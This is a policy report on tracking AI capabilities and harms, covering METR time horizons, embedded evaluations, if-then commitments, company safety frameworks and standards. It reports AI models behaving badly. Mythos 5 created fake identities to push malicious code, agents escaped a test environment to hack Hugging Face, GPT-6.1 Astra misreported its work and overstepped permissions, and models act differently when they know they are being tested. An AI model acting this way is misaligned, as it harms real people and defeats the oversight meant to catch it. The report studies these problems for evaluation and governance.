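One way to measure what the inputs produce is to test how well a model predicts text, the skill that the first and usually largest stage of training improves. OpenAI recently published results for 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own computer code that it had kept out of training. The measure is log-perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that it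 fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. The results are useful for monitoring because OpenAI used the same test on models spanning four years. But nobody outside the company can repeat the test, and a better score at predicting code doesn't show what new things a model can do.

### How METR measures a time horizon

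A test score such as 85% means little to someone who doesn't know the test. METR therefore describes how capable a model is by how long its tasks take people. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure, which has four steps:

1. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people take one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long.
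2. An AI agent, meaning a model with software that lets it use tools, tries each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent got the score by cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, which can be written as

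chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon and *b* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose the curve that best fits an agent's results has *h* = 2 hours and *b* = 1. It then predicts:

| Time the task takes a person | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
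| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

This agent has a time horizon of two hours. A company that needs it to succeed four times out of five should give it tasks of half an hour or less.

An AI's time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long the AI can work on its own. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project, as a freelancer would be. Someone who already knew the code might need much less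 time.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon measure and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or slightly more than tripled each year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that it now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year. The best public model had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation.

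### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

METR has been running out of tasks that models fail, and it needs failures as well as successes to locate the 50% point on the curve. The task set that METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, of which only 31 took a person eight hours or more. The result for Claude Opus 4.6, released the following month, was about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that results above 16 hours on those tasks were unreliable.

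Longer tasks are expensive to add. If three professionals each attempt a 100-hour task, METR has to pay for 300 hours of expert work for one data point, and some of them may fail. For some tasks, METR uses an expert's estimate of the time instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to see how much uncertainty about the human times matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

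An error of a factor of 2.3 may be tolerable for tracking the trend. When the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, such an error changes the date at which models reach a given level by only about four months. The error matters much more if a law or a company's safety policy sets a threshold at, say, 40 hours, because it could be unclear whether a model has crossed it.

Statistical choices also matter more when there are few long tasks. In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI systems as tasks that take people half an hour, and that difficulty climbs steadily after that. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much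 easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth may have been less impressive than it looked.

A bigger gap is that most of METR's tasks are ones it can check automatically. Developers can train models on huge numbers of such tasks, because a computer can check whether the model succeeded. There is no such check for whether a research direction is promising. METR has started testing this kind of judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. They are improving, though, as METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while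 models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". Such coarse grades make it difficult to draw a trend line.

Tests on real work also give lower results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two models with the highest scores on its index of general capability. OpenAI has likewise reported that its models do worse on tasks assigned by its employees than on METR's original tasks.

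Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws a stronger conclusion from data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found on real work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap would take about a year and a half to close at METR's rate of growth, but Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon has been growing much more slowly. However, the horizons he compares with the companies' data were extrapolated from other test scores, not measured by METR, so the chart itself may be sound. His evidence is a better reason to doubt forecasts that treat METR's tasks as typical of all research.

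Another approach is to measure how much AI helps people. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. All had eight hours to make the same AI training software run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus group did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This kind of experiment doesn't require tasks that AI fails at when working alone, but it is slow and needs many participants, and so far it covers one task.

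### Tracking use and harm

Even a perfect capability test would not show what people do with AI, and adoption surveys disagree widely about that. In autumn 2025, about one in ten American firms told the Census Bureau that they had recently used AI to produce goods or services. In a McKinsey survey from the same year, 88% of respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. These figures can both be true because the surveys measured different things. The Census Bureau counts a five-person plumbing company as one firm, just like a bank, and it asked a narrower question. McKinsey's respondents were mostly from larger organisations, and they could answer yes if just one department used a chatbot.

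Neither survey shows how much work the AI does. Companies that sell AI have better data on this, and since 2025 Anthropic has published analyses of which occupational tasks people bring to Claude. This is close to the task-by-task tracking that Whittlestone and Clark proposed. But a company has data only on its own customers, and it can stop publishing at any time. It also usually can't tell whether someone used an answer, threw it away or lost a job because of it.

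The main public sources on harm are incident records. The AI Incident Database, which the Partnership on AI launched in 2020, collects reports of harm or near-harm, mostly from the news. The OECD, a group of mainly rich countries, runs a similar monitor that searches news articles automatically. Engineers can use these records to learn how earlier systems failed, but the records are much less useful as statistics. A rise in reported incidents might mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people are using it, or that more journalists are writing about it. Aviation authorities can divide accidents by the number of flights, but nobody has an equivalent count of AI use.

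Incident records also miss harms that the victim doesn't notice. A job applicant rejected by faulty screening software may never learn that the employer used AI. Testing the software directly, as NIST did with face recognition, would find such errors without waiting for a complaint. Incidents inside AI companies are even harder to detect, because the public learns of them only if the company or an affected outsider discloses them. New laws requiring some developers to report serious incidents should help.

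### Who does the tracking

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said then that it would focus on risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. It tests leading models before and after release, with the developers' agreement, and has no power to demand access. It also produced Inspect, free software for running AI tests, which METR adopted in January to replace METR's own system.

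The American equivalent is part of NIST. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing. The department told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems as well as American ones. That September the center published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones.

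Both institutes therefore have narrower remits than Whittlestone and Clark proposed in 2021. The pair's most detailed example was bias in products already on sale, which neither institute now has as a main task.

Epoch AI and METR are nonprofits that set their own agendas. Epoch AI covers the widest range of quantities, including compute, data centres, chip sales, company finances and polls on AI use. METR focuses on whether AI systems can act on their own and speed up AI research. It also works with the British institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

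The International AI Safety Report summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how developers can reduce them. It does no testing of its own and makes no policy recommendations. Governments commissioned it after the first global AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. An annual report gives officials from many countries a common set of facts, but if time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow tenfold between editions. For this reason, the writers have also published shorter updates in between.

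### Models that the public can't see

METR's regularly updated chart covers only public models, which can be well behind what a company is using internally. For example, by 23 September METR (2026) had judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully. METR published this on 9 November, almost seven weeks later. It was not paid for the work, and it relied on the kind of remote access that customers use plus some information from Anthropic. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

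Testing a finished model shortly before release also misses much of what could go wrong. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from the evaluation group Apollo Research, gives three reasons. Some of the worst risks could arise while a company is using a model internally, for instance if the model interfered with the training of its successor. Safety also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model, and testers can't examine those by sending the model questions. Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so they may behave better than usual. Apollo Research points to a recent hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a problem that arose much earlier in development than the stage a final test would cover.

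In October 2026 Anthropic began giving outside evaluators much more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, shortly after the company had promised outside evaluation in a White House accord. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic reasoned that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, but it can let outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions. METR can publish without Anthropic's permission, as Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but Anthropic can require it to remove sensitive details.

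The first major result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), showed how much that exception can cover, because Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The assessment estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) summarises the main finding: Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times was plausible, and AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and his colleagues, who forecast AI progress, moved their predictions earlier because of this finding.

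Readers therefore have to take the twofold estimate largely on trust. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's conclusions depended on it, and it published a table describing the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is far better than publishing a report without disclosing the gaps, but other researchers still can't check whether METR interpreted the evidence correctly, and METR itself wrote that much of the removed evidence could be read in more than one way.

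OpenAI followed in November with narrower arrangements. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) noted that the pilot looked much more restrictive. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

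*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December 2026, in which Transluce staff will study how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception. The staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also see selected internal tests and a large number of past transcripts. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

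Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for models' attempts to undermine the training or controls meant to keep them safe, both during training and while OpenAI's staff use the models. Like Transluce, Apollo Research has the right to publicly explain the limits it worked under.

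The most important restriction in Transluce's agreement is that its staff may examine unreleased models but can't publish any results about them. OpenAI can also ask them to remove confidential information from the public report. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of the company's management and can hear Transluce's complaints directly. If Transluce found a serious problem in an unreleased model, the committee would learn of it, but the public and most governments would not learn of it from the public report. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not yet agreed on the terms.

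## Can tracking give enough warning to act?

When an evaluator finds a dangerous ability in a new model, somebody still has to decide that the finding matters and act on it. Similarly, a river gauge reading of four metres becomes a warning only once the town knows that its streets flood at six metres, that the river is rising half a metre an hour, and that moving everyone to higher ground takes three hours. The water will reach the streets in four hours, so the town has an hour to spare.

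AI companies and governments have no earlier AI catastrophe to learn from, so they have to guess which level of AI capability is dangerous. Experts dispute the measurements, capabilities have been improving at an increasing pace, and few officials know how long their own response would take.

### Choosing what to watch

In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone, who also co-wrote the proposal for government monitoring, set out a way to choose warning signs. The title refers to the birds that coal miners took underground because bad air would affect the birds first. The method has three steps:

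1. Experts choose an outcome to watch for and name the milestones that AI would probably pass on the way to it.
2. They draw a map together, with an arrow from each milestone to everything it would directly help to bring about.
3. They look for the milestones with the most outgoing arrows. These are the canaries, and they deserve the closest monitoring.

Suppose the outcome is an AI system that can break into a well-defended company without human help. A much simplified map might look like this:

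| Milestone | What it would help to bring about | Outgoing arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Write a convincing email | Impersonating an employee for a week | 1 |
| Understand a large, unfamiliar program | Finding a new flaw in major software | 1 |
| Complete tasks that take a person a full day | Impersonating an employee; finding a new flaw; moving through a network unnoticed | 3 |
| Impersonate an employee for a week | The break-in | 1 |
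| Find a new flaw in major software | The break-in | 1 |
| Move through a company's network unnoticed | The break-in | 1 |

The day-long task is the canary here, because progress on it brings three other milestones closer. Progress on convincing emails brings only one closer, though it might get more attention from the press. Someone with money for only one good test should test long tasks. By METR's measure, public models passed the day-long milestone during 2026, so an observer using the map would now watch the three abilities that depend on it.

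The map's arrows don't show how much time separates one milestone from the next. If a single round of training improves everything on the map at once, the warning milestone arrives at the same time as the danger it was meant to signal. Experts can also leave out a route. The map above has no milestone for inventing fake people to get malicious code accepted into public software. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes an Anthropic model attempting this during a British government test in July 2026.

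### If-then commitments

Knowing where to look doesn't settle what to do. Several companies have tried to settle it with if-then commitments, in which they promise to take a particular precaution once a model shows a particular capability. Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons, and it has four parts:

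- **The threshold**, or "tripwire", is the ability to guide a novice through making and releasing a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. Karnofsky pictures someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The model crosses the threshold if it gives this person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%.
- **The test** has to show whether a model is near that point.
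- **The safeguards** are protections that a determined user can't talk the model out of, and security good enough to stop terrorists from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make it work.
- **If the safeguards aren't ready**, the company doesn't release the model or even store it. In practice it would probably have to pause development as its models approached the threshold.

The test is the hardest part. In the most informative version, researchers would give novices the model and basic equipment, tell them to make the weapon, and compare them with a group that had only textbooks and a search engine. Nobody could responsibly run that experiment. Researchers can use a harmless substitute in a laboratory, but this is slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play the AI in a chat program, to learn where novices get stuck, and turn the conversations into quick automatic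 tests. In 2024 companies mostly relied on even simpler tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry.

Simple tests are useful because they are easier than the real task. A model that can't answer the test questions is unlikely to be much help to a terrorist, though one that can might not be much help either. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer, so that safeguards take effect when tests show that the threshold is close.

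Karnofsky expected the idea to appeal to people who disagree about how fast AI is moving. Those who think the dangerous capability is decades away can accept the commitment because it will require little beyond testing, and those who expect it next year can accept it because the safeguards will arrive soon. The commitment also gives a company's security staff something to plan for. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes six capabilities that might warrant such commitments. Karnofsky thought the approach suited sudden catastrophes better than harm that builds up through many small incidents.

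### One threshold in practice

OpenAI's version is its Preparedness Framework, which covers hacking among other dangers. Under the first edition, from 2023, OpenAI could release a model only if safeguards reduced its risk to "medium", and could develop it further only if they reduced the risk to "high" or below. A revision in April 2025 kept two levels, High and Critical. If a model reached Critical, OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified good enough safeguards.

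GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level for hacking. On 7 August 2026, after internal tests, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" such capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was expanding safety testing and had paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, according to the journalist Deepa Seetharaman, OpenAI said the model needed extra layers of protection during development as well as at release.

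OpenAI released Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the threshold. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said it had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful hacking. At first it limited the model to businesses so they could fix their own security weaknesses, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

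OpenAI acted before it was sure, as Karnofsky's buffer requires, and it restricted its own staff as well as its customers. But it released the model only 27 days after announcing that it couldn't rule out the danger. OpenAI had chosen the threshold, run the tests and judged its own safeguards, so outsiders had little basis for saying whether 27 days was enough. It also made an ordinary mistake in a health test, setting it up wrongly, and later corrected several scores in the model's safety documentation (OpenAI, 2026). A similar mistake in a hacking test could put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

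### Did the frameworks get stricter?

In 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had published frameworks that allowed for a pause if safeguards weren't ready. Since then the companies have mostly made the tests and safeguards more specific while weakening the promise to stop.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision mainly tightened its safety policy. It added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, and it extended safety reviews to some models the company used only internally. OpenAI's April 2025 revision described safeguards in more detail, but it also dropped persuasion from the list of tracked dangers and allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protection.

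Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026. It had previously promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. Its new policy committed it to delay only if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. The policy also added regular public reports on risk. Anthropic reasoned that stopping alone would achieve little if less careful companies carried on.

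Karnofsky anticipated this problem in a 2024 paper and suggested an escape clause for companies whose less careful rivals are close to building something more capable. Such a clause makes companies more willing to sign, but in a close race it could release all of them at once, because each can point to another as the less careful rival.

Developers became stricter in practice later in 2026. Seetharaman reported that OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks after its agents broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face. In November, Anthropic delayed training its next model to improve its security and alignment. But managers made these decisions case by case and can decide differently next time. The written commitments on what happens when a safeguard is missing were looser at the end of 2026 than in 2024.

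### Tests that changed a decision

In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a Wall Street Journal story (Zeff, 2026), reported that it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and worse at asking permission before continuing with tasks. It also sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model wasn't reliable enough to release safely. The company confirmed that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

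This is good evidence that a company will sometimes act on a test result even when doing so is a real setback for it. However, the decision had little to do with the capability thresholds at the centre of the frameworks. GPT-6.1 Astra failed because it behaved worse than the model before it. That comparison is fairly easy, since OpenAI could run the same tests on both models and didn't have to work out how much deception would be catastrophic. The setback was also limited. OpenAI said it would concentrate on safer and more capable successors, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

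Capability tests have more often changed the terms of a release than prevented it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it couldn't rule out that the model had passed its threshold for help with weapons, so it switched on stronger safeguards as a precaution. Semafor compares the limited release of GPT-6 Astra with Anthropic's earlier decision to restrict access to its Mythos model. In each case the company had something to gain from a partial release, so these cases don't show what a company would do if the only adequate response were to stop for a year.

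### Forecasts that were too slow

Safeguards take time to build, so a company has to predict roughly when it will need them. Even people who measure AI for a living have found such predictions hard. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the best time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. Seven weeks later, after the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, she called this forecast much too conservative and guessed that the time horizon would pass 100 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her January forecast, but METR had switched to harder tasks by then, so the result doesn't show which forecast was better.

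METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was moving surprised even the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who are known for expecting rapid progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance that AI would reach the "superhuman AI researcher" milestone before 2029. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. After the estimate came out, Lifland and colleagues all thought AI would probably reach the milestone in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down.

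An if-then commitment depends on a test result rather than a date, so it doesn't need an accurate forecast when the company can respond immediately, for example by withholding a model. Forecasting matters more when the response takes time to prepare. Nobody can install security strong enough to resist a foreign intelligence service in the week after a bad test result. In Karnofsky's account of these commitments, companies predict when they will reach a threshold so that they can hire enough people beforehand.

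### Tests that models have outgrown

A test stops giving useful warning once models answer nearly every question correctly. When researchers released Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, the best model scored 13.4%. The newsletter Understanding AI later reported a score of 44.7% for Google's Gemini 3.1, the leading model by then, and expected gains to slow as scores neared 100%. At that stage, a large improvement in ability might raise the score by only a point or two.

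METR's tasks were close to this stage in February. They included 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and according to Cotra, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR can add harder tasks, but doing so changes how the trend is measured partway through. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a new set of tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, with mostly the same models. For a threshold three doublings away, that cuts the warning from about 16 months to 13, although the models are no more capable.

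If-then commitments run into a problem when models outgrow the tests. Once a model passes all the easy tests, the company can no longer use them to rule out danger, so it has to run slow experiments with human participants or assume the model is dangerous. Anthropic made that assumption in 2025, and OpenAI tightened its security in August 2026 before it was certain. Acting without certainty is sensible when the safeguard is moderately expensive, like an extra filter. A halt in development is much harder to sustain this way, because competitors and investors will ask for evidence that the danger is real, and the easy tests can't provide it.

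### Models that think they are being tested

Another weakness of behavioural tests is that the model may react to the test itself. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) encountered this problem in July 2026, when it gave seven models a hacking challenge on a simulated network in 122 runs, with internet access on and the developers' safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 10 runs in which a model acted against real people or organisations without permission. Nine of these were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of lasting real-world harm.

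It was unclear whether the model had understood that the people were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the exercise, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar behaviour, though less strongly.

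Good results therefore become less reassuring, and bad ones become easier to dismiss, since a company can say that its model was only playing along. Newer models behaved better in the replays, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the models realised they were being tested. If awareness is the reason, the improvement might disappear in ordinary use.

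Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because a model that wrongly decides its surroundings are fake is dangerous whatever its intentions. But the advice gives evaluators no way to tell whether a model that behaved well would have done the same if it had believed the situation was real.

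The incident also shows that capability measurements can be slow to affect decisions, even in an organisation that specialises in them. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and it admits it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The unauthorised behaviour began on 25 July. AISI had no alarm for this particular danger, and noticed on 28 July when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. It then stopped every run within an hour.

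### Explaining a warning away

People may also see a warning and decide it doesn't count. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* asks what someone writing a commitment in 2020 would have listed as a reason to pause. One likely reason is AI that deceives people or pretends to share its developers' aims. Models have since done this or come close, and development has continued. The essay concludes that companies should act as though they had made the commitment in 2020, and pause until they know which safeguards are appropriate.

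A defender could answer that a list written in 2020 would have been bad. "Deceptive behaviour" covers everything from a model that misreports whether it ran a test to one that plots against its developers, and only some of that justifies stopping. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that companies should develop their risk management the way they develop products, by releasing early versions and improving them. On this view, people should expect to revise their first thresholds.

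Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is revising a threshold because it has learned something or because the threshold has become inconvenient. It would be easier if the company published its reasons before its models got close to the old threshold. OpenAI's 2025 revision came more than a year before Astra reached Critical, which counts in its favour, but OpenAI wrote the escape clause in the same revision.

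### How many months of warning?

If a capability doubles at a steady rate, the time left before it reaches a threshold is

warning time = *d* × log₂(*T*/*C*)

where *d* is the doubling time, *T* is the threshold and *C* is the current level. The logarithm counts the doublings still to come. A threshold eight times above today's level is three doublings away, so at METR's rate of one every 3.6 months the warning time is 3 × 3.6 = 10.8 months, or about 11. In METR's terms, the best public models would go from 27 hours to 216, which is more than five weeks of full-time human work.

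| Threshold, relative to today's level | Warning time if capability doubles every 3.6 months | Warning time if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.6 months | 7 months |
| 4 times | 7.2 months | 14 months |
| 8 times | 10.8 months | 21 months |
| 16 times | 14.4 months | 28 months |

The last column uses the doubling time that METR found for 2019 to 2025. Someone who used that doubling time in early 2025 to plan for a threshold eight times the level at the time would have expected almost twice as much warning as the current rate allows.

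Even 11 months is probably an overestimate. If the human task times behind the estimate are wrong by a factor of 2.3, the threshold could be about four months closer. If the results also come out seven weeks late, as METR's judgement of Mythos 5.2 did, only about five months are left. Companies' internal models may be even closer to the threshold. But an error in the opposite direction would add four months, and if Naam is right that AI is improving more slowly on real work, the useful warning could be much longer.

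These months have to cover the whole response. If a response takes *L* months, the latest level at which people can start and still finish in time is

starting level = *T* / 2^(*L*/*d*)

Some recent responses give a rough idea of *L*. The last column shows when each would have to begin to be ready for a threshold of 216 hours:

| Response | How long it took | Time horizon at which it must begin |
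|---|---|---|
| OpenAI prepares Astra for release after saying it can't rule out Critical capabilities | 27 days | 182 hours |
| Experts appointed by the European Commission write the code of practice for general-purpose AI | 9 months | 38 hours |
| California's frontier AI law, SB 53, goes from bill to force | 12 months | 21 hours |
| Anthropic goes from promising stronger safeguards to first using them, 2023 to 2025 | 20 months | 4.6 hours |
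| EU rules for general-purpose models take effect after the release of ChatGPT | 32 months | 27 minutes |

With public models at 27 hours, the company and the regulator still have time to act. A legislature as quick as California's is slightly late, and California had a head start because much of the argument had already taken place over a more demanding bill, which its governor had vetoed a few months earlier. The European rules would have had to begin at a level that the best models passed before March 2025. OpenAI could restrict a model within weeks, but Anthropic's stronger safeguards took 20 months to go from a written promise to use, longer than the whole warning period.

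These durations could be shorter. Anthropic wasn't rushing for all of those 20 months, and legislatures can move quickly in an emergency. In March 2020 the US Congress passed a pandemic relief package of about $2 trillion within weeks. But sending out money was a familiar task, and the government already had agencies to do it. A law on AI testing would depend on inspectors and test procedures that may not exist.

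In September 2024, Karnofsky guessed that if-then commitments might be mature enough for formal standards in about two years, and that regulation could follow. He warned that they might not be ready if AI advanced quickly. At the current rate of doubling, time horizons can increase a hundredfold in two years. A legislature that waits for the same warning as the companies will probably act too late, so it would have to give a regulator the necessary power in advance and let a later test result determine when the regulator uses it.

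## How are safety standards made, and how long do they take?

Before a regulator can act on a test result, somebody has to specify how to run the test in enough detail that companies and courts will accept the result. Standards bodies do this work. Most are private organisations, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards institutes. Its standards are voluntary unless a government or a large customer requires them. In 2023 the European Union asked its standards bodies to fill in the technical details of its AI law, and the first of the resulting standards took legal effect in October 2026.

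### Products, management and measurement

A product standard specifies what a product must be like or be able to do. One ISO standard fixes the dimensions of shipping containers, so that a crane in Rotterdam can lift a container packed in Shanghai. A draft European standard on logging covers the records an AI system keeps while it runs. If a recruitment system rejected every applicant over fifty, an investigator could use those records to find out why.

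A management standard specifies how an organisation should run its work. The best-known one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and its sister body for electrical technology, the IEC, published in December 2023. A company that follows it must assess the risks of its AI systems, make particular people responsible for them, audit its own work and correct what the audit finds. Outside auditors can certify that it does so, and Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. The certificate is evidence that the company has a working procedure for handling risks, but it is little evidence that a particular model is safe, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limits on a model's capabilities.

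A measurement standard specifies how to test something, so that two laboratories examining the same system get comparable results. ISO and the IEC published one in 2022 for systems that sort things into categories, such as spam filters. A standard for testing dangerous capabilities would have to specify details such as the test software, because a difference in test software accounted for the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3.

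Standards bodies have made the least progress on measurement and product testing, the areas a capability threshold would depend on most. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) found that they had concentrated on terminology and had recently moved on to management, while measurement and product testing needed more work. Management standards are easier to agree on early and go out of date more slowly because they can require a company to test its models without specifying which test to use.

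*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) distinguishes standards that companies want to follow from those that somebody has to enforce. Laptop makers follow the Wi-Fi standard without enforcement because few people would buy a laptop that couldn't connect. A factory that cuts its pollution pays the full cost while its neighbours get most of the benefit, so it needs another reason to comply, such as enforcement.

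Companies have an incentive to adopt ISO's environmental management standard because a certificate improves their reputation with regulators. Certification can cost more than $100,000 per site, yet by 2017 there were over 360,000 certificates in 171 countries. As Cihon points out, the standard spread better practices but did not solve the larger environmental problems.

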